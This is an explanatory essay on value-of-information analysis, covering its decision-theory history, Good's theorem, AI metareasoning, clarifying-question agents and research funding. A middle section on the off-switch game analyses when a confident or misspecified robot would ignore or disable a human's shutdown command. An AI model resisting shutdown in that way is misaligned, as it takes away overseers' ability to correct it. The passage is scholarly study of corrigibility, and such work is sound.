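# Value of information analysis in effective altruism and AI safety

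## The calculation and its main theorem, 1959–1967

In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves the decision's expected result. For example, an oil company might pay for a seismic survey before deciding whether to drill, or a doctor might order a scan before deciding whether to treat a patient. The value of the survey or scan depends on how likely its result is to change the choice and how much better the new choice would be. By this definition, information that would not change any choice has no value.

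The method came out of business statistics in the United States around 1960. Designers of AI systems, health economists, charity funders and forecasters of AI risk have since adopted it, as have effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School priced information in money in his 1959 textbook *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions*. Two years later, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer measured the gain in utility, which can also reflect a dislike of risk, and showed how to value a sample before collecting it. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, then asked in *Information Value Theory* (1966) how much a decision maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal one unknown quantity. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces three different measures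 to these sources: expected money, expected utility and a maximum buying price.

Howard also explained why he needed a new theory rather than Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of information, which depends only on probabilities. If a man is as likely to lose his fortune on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same number of bits. Howard concluded that a decision maker cannot judge how much an uncertainty matters from a measure that ignores consequences.

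### Definitions and a worked example

Write U(a, θ) for the utility of option a when the true state of the world is θ. The expected utility of an option is its utility in each state, weighted by the probability of that state and summed. The prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before a piece of evidence y comes in. The posterior is the set held afterwards, which Bayes' rule gives as

P(θ | y) = P(y | θ) P(θ) / P(y).

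Three quantities then share one form, as Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, sets them out. Each is the expected utility of deciding after learning something, minus the expected utility of deciding now:

EVPI = E[ maxₐ U(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) ]

EVPPI(φ) = E[ maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) | φ ] ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) ]

EVSI(y) = E[ maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) | y ] ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) ]

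The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of learning the exact truth about everything uncertain in the decision, so no study can be worth more than the EVPI. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning the exact truth about one quantity φ, or a group of quantities, while the rest stay uncertain. Health economists later used it to identify which quantities were worth studying in a trial. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a real study or test y, whose results can be wrong. A study is worth running if its EVSI exceeds its cost.

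Information gain is a different sort of quantity. It is the expected reduction in Shannon's entropy H, where H = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ):

Information gain = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | y) ]

No option and no utility appears in it.

Suppose someone must choose between option A, which yields 10 units of utility for certain, and option B, which yields 30 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. B has an expected utility of 7.5, so without further information she would choose A. A clairvoyant could tell her in advance whether B will yield 30. She would then choose B if it will and A if it won't, for an expected utility of 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15. The EVPI is therefore 15 − 10 = 5.

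A test could replace the clairvoyant. If the test is right 80% of the time, whether or not B would pay, a positive result has probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. A positive result raises the probability that B pays from 0.25 to 0.2/0.35, or about 0.57, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.08.

| | Positive result (probability 0.35) | Negative result (probability 0.65) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
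| Option A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 17.1 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| Better of the two | 17.1 | 10 | 12.5 |

The chooser with the test expects 12.5, against 10 without it. The EVSI is 2.5, half of what the clairvoyant's report is worth.

A test that is right only 60% of the time has a positive result with probability 0.45, after which B succeeds with probability one third. B is then worth 10, the same as A. No result makes B the better option, so the test is worth nothing, even though it reduces the entropy from 0.81 bits to an expected 0.79, an information gain of about 0.02 bits. In this problem, the value of a test rises linearly from zero at 60% accuracy to 5 at 100%, while its information gain is positive at any accuracy above 50%. Learning the result of an unrelated fair coin toss would provide one bit, more than the 0.81 bits from complete knowledge about B, but would be worth nothing here.

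On a graph of the best available option's expected utility against the probability p that B pays, the line is flat at 10 until p reaches one third, then rises as 30p. A test can move the chooser's belief above or below the prior, and its value is the average height of the line at the possible posteriors minus its height at the prior. That value is zero if all the posteriors lie on the same straight section, and positive only if they fall on both sides of the bend at one third.

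In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2026) uses the curvature of this line to compare decision problems. Information is worth more in one problem than in another, for every prior and every source of information, exactly when the first problem's line minus the second's is convex (bends only upward). Adding an option can therefore make research less worthwhile. For example, suppose a hedge, option C, yields 16 if B would have succeeded and 9 if not. C is worth 10.75 at the prior, so adding it to A and B makes it the default and lowers the value of the 80% test from 2.5 to 1.75. The hedge flattens the bend because it becomes the best choice at some beliefs where A was best and some where B was best. Whitmeyer finds that for a single added option to make information more valuable whatever the prior, it must displace only one existing option as the best choice.

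### Howard's bidding problem

In Howard's own example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. It doesn't know its cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The two are independent. The company earns its bid, b, minus the cost if it wins, and nothing if it loses.

With no further information, a company that bids b wins with probability 1 − b/2 and expects a cost of 1/2, so its expected profit is (1 − b/2)(b − 1/2). The best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96.

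- If a clairvoyant reveals the cost c, the best bid becomes 1 + c/2. Averaged over all costs the profit is 28/96, so the cost is worth 1/96.
- If the clairvoyant reveals the rival bid instead, the company bids just below it whenever it exceeds 1/2, and otherwise stays out. The expected profit is 54/96, so the rival bid is worth 27/96.
- If the clairvoyant reveals both, the company undercuts the rival whenever the rival's bid exceeds the true cost. The expected profit is 56/96, so the pair is worth 29/96.

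The two separate EVPPIs add up to 28/96, less than the 29/96 for learning both. Knowing the cost is worth twice as much to a company that already knows the rival bid, because the company can then turn down contracts that would lose money. In other cases the sum is too high. Two infallible tests of option B are worth 5 each but only 5 together. So a list of the separate values of uncertainties does not give the value of resolving several of them, and an item near the bottom may matter a good deal once another has been settled.

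Howard's price and Raiffa and Schlaifer's utility gain are equivalent for a risk-neutral decision maker. Without risk neutrality, they can also rank sources of information differently across separate decisions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example with two departments of a risk-averse firm. The first department can accept or decline a bet that wins or loses 1,000 dollars with equal chances. The second chooses between a sure 1,000 dollars and a bet that wins 2,000 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 2,000. Both use the firm's exponential utility function, under which aversion to risk does not vary with wealth. At a risk tolerance of 3,000 dollars, knowing the outcome of the first bet in advance raises expected utility by 0.142, and knowing the outcome of the second raises it by 0.123. Yet the firm should pay at most about 460 dollars for the first piece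 of information and at most about 620 for the second. The paper advises organisations that care about risk against comparing departments by utility gain.

### Good's theorem

Information does not have a negative value in any of these examples. The statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that under certain conditions free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision.

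The proof is short. Let P(k) be the probability of result k, and let v(j, k) be the expected utility of option j once result k is in. Someone who decides now gets

maxⱼ Σₖ P(k) v(j, k),

and someone who waits for the result gets

Σₖ P(k) maxⱼ v(j, k).

The best option at present, j*, is still available after any result k, so the best option then is at least as good as j*. Multiplying by P(k) and summing over the results shows that the second expression is at least as large as the first. It is strictly larger if some possible result would make j* inferior to another option. In the table above, deciding now yields the larger of the two averages, 10, while waiting yields the average of the two larger entries, 12.5. The off-switch game, a later model of why a machine might let a person switch it off, uses the same inequality.

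Others found this result before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s on two manuscript pages, which include a drawing of the upward-bending curve. Skyrms reproduces part of them in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990). Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson with the first published version, a more general result that she proved in 1931. Leonard Savage had a version in 1954.

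The guarantee is about expected value, so a particular result can still leave the chooser worse off. There is a 15% chance that the 80% test comes out positive and B yields nothing, in which case a chooser who trusts the test loses the 10 she would have had from A. Evidence can do harm even when it is true. Pettigrew imagines someone who would rather stay at home than risk rain. She correctly learns that the day is either sunny or windy and goes out, but it is windy and she would have been better off at home.

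The proof assumes four conditions. First, the evidence must be free, in both money and time. Second, the decision maker must maximise expected utility and expect to keep doing so. Third, she must expect to learn a true answer from a fixed set of mutually exclusive answers, and to update on it by Bayes' rule. Fourth, the act of learning must not change the options' payoffs or how likely the states are. The first condition rarely holds, because almost no evidence is free, but this is easily corrected by subtracting the cost. The other three conditions have been more disputed.

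### When a condition fails

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that people have good reason to doubt that they will update as Bayes' rule requires, and that this doubt can oblige them to refuse free and relevant information. Free information can also be worth refusing when the possible answers overlap. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives a version of a well-known puzzle about an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of four positions. A glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 2, the observer is left with 1, 2 and 3, and thinks an odd number twice as likely as an even one; if it is at an odd position, she favours even. If she is offered a bet on either at reasonable odds, she will always bet on the wrong one after glancing, whereas without glancing she would decline both bets and lose nothing.

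Learning can also change the payoffs. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the villain is. He adapted the case from *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), in which Bradley and Steele consider a friend who offers to give away the end of a novel. They hold that such evidence is not really free, because the knowledge itself changes the utility of an outcome. That seems right, though it narrows the theorem. Skyrms has a harder case for followers of evidential decision theory, which values an act by what the act is evidence for. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she foresaw that the player would take that box and leave a visible $1,000. If the player peeks into the closed box, he will take the $1,000 as well, whatever he sees. For him, peeking is therefore evidence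 that the box is empty, so he turns down the free look.

#### Attitudes to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak replaces expected utility with a different rule. As *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) presents it, an agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives every uncertain gain less weight than its probability.

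Suppose this agent can take a free test that is right 85% of the time before choosing between A and B. The test would be worth about 3.1 to an expected-utility maximiser. The cautious agent knows that after a positive result she would switch to B, whose risk-weighted value would then be about 12.8. Before she sees the result, however, taking the test gives her a 0.1125 probability of ending up with 0, a 0.675 probability of 10, and a 0.2125 probability of 30. The risk-weighted value of that prospect is 0.8875² × 10 + 0.2125² × 20, or about 8.8. This is less than the sure 10 from A, so she refuses the test and would pay up to 1.2 to avoid it.

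This happens with more than one formula. Many people prefer a certain 1,000 dollars to a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing, a 10% chance of 2,000 and an 89% chance of 1,000. If that 89% instead pays nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of 2,000 to an 11% chance of 1,000. Maurice Allais described such preferences in 1953, and they violate expected utility theory. Suppose a person with these preferences can learn whether her ticket belongs to the 89% before she chooses. If it does, her two options pay the same in either problem. Otherwise the two problems become the same choice, so she cannot keep both preferences. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain that she foresees switching in one of the problems, and there she prefers not to learn about her ticket.

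Some critics count this against theories like Buchak's. She argues that relevant evidence nearly always carries a risk of misleading someone into a worse act than they would have chosen without it. The potential benefit always outweighs that risk for an expected-utility maximiser, but it may not for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

#### Imprecise probabilities

A similar failure occurs when a person's beliefs are too vague for a single probability and a set of probabilities represents them better. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld reported cases in 2008. In Bradley and Steele's version, two urns hold ten black and ten white marbles, ten to each urn, in unknown proportions. A fair coin picks the urn. A bet on the next marble gains 3 if it is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the toss, the probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected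 value of 1. Once the person knows which urn the coin picked, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value anything from −1 to 3. If she follows gamma-maximin, which ranks options by their worst expected value, she will then decline the bet and get 0. Foreseeing this, she would give up any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

Bradley and Steele doubt that paying to avoid free evidence could be worth the money, and they blame the decision rule. They defend a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another option beats it across the whole set of probabilities. This rule allows a person to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires her to.

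Iskandar reaches a more favourable result for gamma-maximin by having the agent choose a complete plan in advance. If the available plans include those that ignore the evidence, information cannot have a negative value. With the urns, the plan "bet, whichever urn it is" keeps the expected value of 1. Ye extends the idea to risk-weighted utility and to the unmarked clock. More evidence is never worse for a person who is certain to follow the plan that looks best at the outset, but such a person must sometimes carry out a plan that they would by then rather abandon. Campbell-Moore and Salow grant that this resolve saves the principle, but they consider the result somewhat trivial, and it does not help a person who expects to reconsider. Information can also be worth more to a gamma-maximin agent than it is under any single probability in the set. In Iskandar's two-state example, perfect information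 is worth 2 to the agent but at most 1 under any of those probabilities.

#### Information that others react to

The remaining failure can occur without any unusual attitude to risk or belief. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits Jack Hirshleifer with showing, in 1971, that other people's responses to information can leave everyone worse off. For example, suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 and the other nothing, with equal chances, and utility is the square root of income. If they agree beforehand to share, each is sure of 50, a utility of about 7.1. If a free public forecast names the lucky farmer before they have agreed, that farmer will not share, so before the forecast each faces an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, an expected utility of 5. Neither farmer can avoid this loss by ignoring the forecast, because the other will still use it. Good's theorem would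 apply again to a farmer who saw the forecast in secret. She would agree to share only if her own harvest was going to fail, which would raise her expected utility to about 8.5.

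## AI systems that weigh whether to think, ask or defer

Good's theorem assumes that evidence is free, but even working out what one's existing evidence implies takes time. James Matheson, a decision analyst at the Stanford Research Institute, assigned an economic value to that work in 1968. *The Economics of Decision Making* (Rice, 1974) credits him with the idea that the purpose of analysis is to supply data for the main decision, so its value is whatever the data add to that decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that I. J. Good independently proposed, also in 1968, that a chess program could choose its search steps in this way.

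Rice applied the idea to every part of an analysis. He treated asking an expert for a probability or running a simulation as an experiment, because the result may change the analyst's estimates. For one class of problems, he showed that an analyst can work out the value of such an experiment knowing only how far the mean of an estimate is likely to shift.

### When to stop thinking

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a general rule for computer programs in 1991. The program has a current favourite action, α, and some computations it could run before acting, such as looking further down one line of play. Running computation S gives it a new estimate û of each action's utility. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, set out the resulting value of computation, which amounts to

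Value of computation(S) = E[ maxᵢ ûᵢ ] − E[ û_α ] − TC(|S|),

where TC(|S|) is the cost of the time that S takes. The first two terms are an EVSI, with a computation in place of a test. The program keeps running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then it acts.

The true value of a computation also depends on what the program might compute next, and there are far too many possible sequences to evaluate. Russell and Wefald therefore valued each computation as if the program would act immediately afterwards. They call this assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), but their program soundly beat a standard search method at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions.

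Hay and Russell, with David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony, object that a program looking one step ahead tends to stop too early, because changing its choice of action often takes more than one computation. In the earlier choice between a sure 10 and a 25% chance of 30, a single simulation that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, like the 60% test before. If each run lowers utility by 0.1, a program that looks one step ahead will not run it. But if errors are independent, two runs will both be positive with probability 0.21, and that result raises the risky option's expected utility to about 12.9. A program that runs the simulation, and repeats it only if the first result is positive, gains 0.6 on average from better choices and loses 0.145 on average from the runs.

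Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favours more computation, so does the best possible rule, so the one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. They also showed that an optimal program runs, on average, no more computations than the EVPI divided by the cost of each one. In the example, the EVPI is 5 and each run costs 0.1, so the average cannot exceed 50, though the program may sometimes need more.

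Looking one step ahead can be enough when the penalty for delay is high. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) reports a simulated diagnosis task in which the one-step rule was exactly optimal. Looking a further step ahead made no difference in 200 runs, because after each laboratory query the penalty for waiting already made stopping the best choice. The result may not carry over to less urgent tasks.

Language models that reason at length before answering may reason for too long. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests that a person may soon give up on a hard problem because more work seems unlikely to help, while a model continues because another step still looks promising. The paper proposes an experiment that would randomly vary the reasoning budget for the same model and problem to measure the value of the extra reasoning.

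Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, use a similar comparison to train agents that must complete many steps on one budget. Before each step, the agent chooses a short or a long spell of reasoning. In some of the tests these are 128 and 1,024 tokens (word fragments), out of a total of 8,192. During training, the researchers copy a half-finished task, allow short reasoning in one copy and long reasoning in the other, and run both to the end. A small controller learns to predict the difference in the quality of the result and in the total work, since careful reasoning now may save repairs later. It chooses long reasoning if

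predicted gain in quality + λ × predicted saving in work − price of the budget used ≥ 0,

where λ sets how much saved work counts against quality. Because both copies run to the end, the predictions cover the later steps that the one-step formula ignores. On 126 programming problems the agent solved 73.8%, against 73.0% when it always reasoned at length, and it used about half as many tokens. But on one of three memory tests, always reasoning at length did better, by 83.9% to 81.3%.

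### Choosing questions about a person's preferences

A system that is learning what a person wants must also decide which questions are worth asking. It can hold a probability distribution over her possible utility functions, ask which of two plans she prefers, and update on the answer. Two competing criteria for choosing the next question are how much the answer would reveal about her preferences and how much it would improve a decision.

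In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Erdem Bıyık and colleagues have a robot learn a person's preferences by asking the question with the largest information gain. For an answer y that depends on preferences w, this is H(y) − E[H(y | w)]. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the answer would be close to random even if the robot knew the person's preferences, as it might be for two nearly identical plans. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give. In simulations and a user study, it produced easier questions and faster learning than a method that considered only the robot's uncertainty.

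Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr had proposed the other criterion in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). Their system advises one person on one decision, such as whether to have a prenatal test. It starts from a distribution of utilities among similar people and asks the question with the highest value of information for that decision. It stops asking when the expected loss from following its current recommendation falls below a set limit.

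The two criteria can give different results. Suppose a cleaning robot must choose a time, morning or evening, and a mode, fast or quiet. The owner is equally likely to prefer either time, and choosing the one she prefers is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that noise gives her migraines. If it does, fast mode is worth 30 less than quiet mode; otherwise, it is worth 2 more. Without asking, the robot would therefore clean quietly.

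| Question | Information gain | Value for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer morning or evening? | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Does noise give you migraines? | 0.47 bits | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises information gain asks about the time, whereas one that picks the question most useful for its decision asks about migraines, because a "no" is 90% likely and would let it switch to fast mode.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) constructs problems in which the most informative computation has an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one. It also proves that information gain and value of information coincide when the final task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. If the possible losses are bounded, information gain sets an upper limit on value, so a question that reveals almost nothing cannot be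 worth much. Information gain is thus a reasonable guide for a robot that will use what it learns in many tasks it cannot yet foresee, but a poor one for a single known decision.

David Lindner and colleagues combine the two criteria in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their system still measures information, but only about the difference in return between two plans that might each be best. It picks the pair whose difference is most uncertain. For the cleaning robot, that pair would be a fast plan and a quiet one, so the robot would ask about migraines. In their experiments, the system matched or outperformed earlier methods with significantly fewer questions because it did not try to learn the whole reward function accurately.

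### The off-switch game

A robot can also leave the decision to a person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot that aims to maximise the human's utility can take an action with utility U, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, can switch it off or let it go ahead. The robot has only a probability distribution over U.

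A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting gives the robot E[max(U, 0)]. Deciding alone gives it the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to let her decide is therefore

E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

This is the EVPI of a choice between U and 0, with the human as the clairvoyant. Like any EVPI, it is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

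For example, suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Acting at once has an expected utility of 10. If the robot waits, there is a 60% chance that the human lets it act, with an average utility of 30, and otherwise it gets 0. Waiting has an expected utility of 18, so the incentive to defer is 8.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever U is. Each mistake lowers the payoff by |U|, so the incentive falls by ε × E[|U|]. In the first row below, E[|U|] is 26, and the incentive becomes negative if she is wrong more than 31% of the time.

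| Robot's belief about U | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Incentive to defer | Error rate that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Anything from −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

All three robots expect the same utility from acting, but the more confident ones gain less from the human's judgement and tolerate fewer mistakes. The robot that is certain gains nothing even from a human who never errs, and would rather disable the switch if she ever does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and reach the same conclusion about a robot that is certain. Ignoring the human is sometimes right. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of a self-driving car on a motorway, which should not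 let a two-year-old passenger switch it off.

A more worrying case is a robot that is confident and wrong. Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the incentive to defer depends on the programmers correctly specifying the robot's prior and its model of reward. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a robot pursues a reward that only the human knows.) Suppose an action has a utility of −100, but the programmers' prior allows only values from 5 to 15. The robot then expects to learn nothing from a shutdown command and treats it as a human error, so the off switch could fail when it is needed. Carey would prefer systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly.

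Work by supporters of the approach suggests two partial answers to Carey. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted, which leaves it uncertain in situations they did not foresee. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, study how a robot could detect that its model of a person is wrong, and suggest that it should err on the side of obedience. Both methods make an overconfident robot less likely, but programmers must still get the first method's wider prior or the second's check for errors right.

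In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber, Russell and colleagues drop a different assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. They find that the best joint strategy may then have the robot avoid the off switch, even if the human is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal.

Suppose an office robot can install an update or let a human decide. Half the time, a check that only the robot sees shows that the update is safe and worth 10. Otherwise, the update is worth 10 if the office has backed up its files and −30 if it has not. These two cases are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. If the robot always defers, a human without a backup expects −10 from the update and refuses it, so the average result is 5. If the robot installs the update without asking after a clean check and defers otherwise, the average rises to 7.5.

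The robot could report the check, and it loses nothing by deferring if it can report everything it knows. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the robot defer less than it would with none, even though communication never lowers the best achievable payoff. Designers may therefore have to give up some expected utility to keep a robot deferential.

### Language models that ask before acting

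A request such as "book a flight to London" leaves out the budget, the departure time and much else. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a language-model agent a rule for deciding whether to ask about such details. Let b be the agent's probabilities for what the user wants, V(b) the expected utility of the best action given b, and b_y its probabilities after answer y. If a question costs c, its net value is

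Σ_y P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b) − c.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. Like Russell and Wefald's rule, this method looks only one step ahead, so the agent can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains:

- guessing one of 100 animals, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess;
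- diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions from real conversations between doctors and patients, with a reward of 10;
- recommending one of three flights to a user with a known history of choices;
- shopping online from requests with some of the details removed.

They compared the rule with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when unsure, or asked until their confidence reached a threshold. By their count, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its largest advantage, 1.36 points, came when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. Two cases show how the rule responded to the stakes. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions, at 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. In the medical task, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the rule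 asked thirteen and got the right one.

The count of 18 is slightly high, because in the combined animal and medical task, at a cost of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the rule and 14.40 with a fixed allowance of up to twenty questions. The rule lost clearly only with Gemini at the two highest costs. At 0.20 per question it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities should not expect to do worse by following the rule than by never asking, so the system probably overestimated the value of its questions.

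It gets those probabilities by prompting the language model to estimate how likely each possible intention is, predict the answers, and then estimate new probabilities for each imagined answer. Good's theorem requires these probabilities to be consistent with Bayes' rule, but nothing ensures that they are. The models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for medical diagnoses, where the reward was ten times higher.

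Other researchers train models to ask clarifying questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question according to how much its answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. Across five models, the trained questioner raised the rate of completed tasks by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps on average. A question can be informative without being worth asking, so Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add a separate reward for asking about requests that the training data label as ambiguous and a penalty for asking about clear ones. One untrained model asked questions about 41% of clear requests and 33% of ambiguous ones. The trained version asked questions about 26% of clear requests and 87% of ambiguous ones.

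In *LAVOIR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) train a small model to predict the value of each question directly. The model routes customers' messages to departments and learns how much each missing fact would raise the probability it gives to the correct department. This is not quite an EVSI, because an answer counts as a gain even if it only makes the model surer of the department it would have chosen anyway. On real customer-service conversations, one question and answer raised accuracy by 8.3 points in the cases where the model chose to ask, and made no clear difference in the others.

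The model could still badly overvalue questions when the material was unfamiliar. In one test, none of the available questions could have changed the decision, yet an early version asked one for 93% of messages. Yılmaz and colleagues then capped the predicted value at 1 − Σp², where each p is the model's probability for one of the possible decisions. A well-calibrated model can't expect to gain more than this from any question. If it gives one department a 95% probability and another 5%, the cap is 0.095. With the cap, the model asked a question for 8.6% of the messages.

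## Deciding which research to fund, from health agencies to GiveWell

A health agency that funds a clinical trial is paying for information, which may cost millions and take years to produce. The agency can then use that information for every later patient who needs the treatment, so the trial's value depends on how many such patients there will be.

### Clinical trials

In *The irrelevance of inference*, the health economist Claxton (1999) argued that an agency should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. In his view, the reason to measure the remaining uncertainty is to find out whether more evidence would be worth its cost.

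Health economists count benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose an agency will pay up to £20,000 per QALY. A new drug costs £4,000 more per patient than the old one, and is equally likely to add 0.1 or 0.4 QALYs. Its net benefit is therefore either −£2,000 or £4,000, an average of £1,000, and the agency should adopt it. If the agency knew the drug's effect, it would keep the old drug in the bad case, for an average of £2,000. Knowing the effect is thus worth £1,000 per patient. To find what this is worth for everyone, economists multiply by the number of patients N in each future year t, discounted at a rate r:

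Population EVPPI = EVPPI per patient × Σₜ Nₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

With 3,000 patients a year for ten years, the total is £30 million before discounting, far more than most trials cost. With 50 patients a year it is £500,000, and a large trial would probably not be worth running.

The EVPPI also helps an agency decide what to study. Suppose the drug's extra cost is uncertain too, and equally likely to be £3,500 or £4,500. If the agency learned only the cost, the drug's expected net benefit would be £1,500 or £500. The agency would adopt the drug in both cases, so the EVPPI of the cost is zero, and the money should go to a trial of the drug's effect rather than a survey of hospital bills.

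These totals assume that the answer arrives at once and that doctors act on it. If the trial takes four years, only patients treated in the remaining six years can benefit, and the £30 million falls to £18 million. Adopting the drug immediately can also make the trial harder to run, because fewer patients will accept a 50% chance of getting the old one.

Economists have used the method to value research on an Alzheimer's drug for patients in the United States, both for the whole decision and for each input to their model. Philips and colleagues apply the same reasoning to dividing a health budget between care and research, and to choosing a study's design, end points and sample size. A pilot study for Britain's health technology assessments aimed to rank proposed studies against one another and against spending on treatment. *Interpretation of the expected value of perfect information and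 research recommendations* systematically reviews how researchers get from an EVPI, the upper limit on the value of further research, to advice about what to fund. It is harder to tell how far health agencies now follow such advice, because a published calculation does not show that it led anyone to fund or refuse a trial.

### A habit of thought

The idea spread in a looser form through LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason and decide better. In November 2011 a graduate student in operations research, writing as Vaniver, posted *Value of Information: Four Examples*. In the first example, a friend sticks gum to one side of a coin and offers to bet on it. If every degree of bias is equally likely beforehand, the side that comes up in one practice toss has a two-thirds chance of coming up again. The practice toss is therefore worth 33 cents to someone who can choose a side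 and will bet a dollar at even odds.

Vaniver had more trouble with the choice of a career, because the hard part is finding the options, and someone who has not begun to look cannot predict what the search will turn up. In the comments, a reader derived a rule for how much it is worth to learn the true difference in value between two options, when that difference follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Learning it is worth about 0.4s if the two options look equally good, but about 0.08s if one already looks better by s.

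The writer Gwern Branwen followed in 2012 with eight examples, applying the method to his self-experiments with nootropics (substances meant to improve thinking) and similar things. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser wrote a post on *How to Measure Anything*, a book by the consultant Douglas Hubbard. Hubbard first trains his clients to give well-calibrated probabilities, then calculates the value of information for every important unknown in their decision. He reports that businesses tend to put the most effort into measuring the variables that are least worth measuring.

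The non-profit Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) brought the idea into its workshops on reasoning. CFAR's *Rationality Checklist*, in use by 2012, includes the habit of thinking about "information-value" before trying something new. Its examples come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. He ordered a $20 exercise ball to see whether sitting on it would help his back or his alertness. After months of delay, he also tried writing with a partner and wrote four times as many words a day.

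Sabien (2021) covers value of information in a few paragraphs on diminishing returns in "Units of Exchange", a chapter of the *Participant Handbook*. Sabien advises someone buying a plane ticket to keep searching while ten more minutes might save $500, and to stop once the remaining prices look alike. Sabien writes that CFAR taught a version of the chapter as a class near the start of every workshop, but CFAR's *Sample Schedule* for a workshop has no class named after either the idea or the chapter. Participants evidently encountered the concept, but these materials do not show that they learned to calculate the value of information.

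### The case for the less-tested option

In *The Moral Value of Information*, Askell (2017) argues that donors choosing between two equally promising interventions should generally prefer the one with less evidence behind it, although they usually prefer the one with more. She compares an untested coin with one that has been tossed a million times and come up heads about half the time. Both should be given a 50% probability of heads on the next toss, but five heads in a row would change that probability a lot for the untested coin and hardly at all for the other. Askell calls the untested coin's probability less resilient. New evidence is more likely to change it, and so more likely to improve a later decision.

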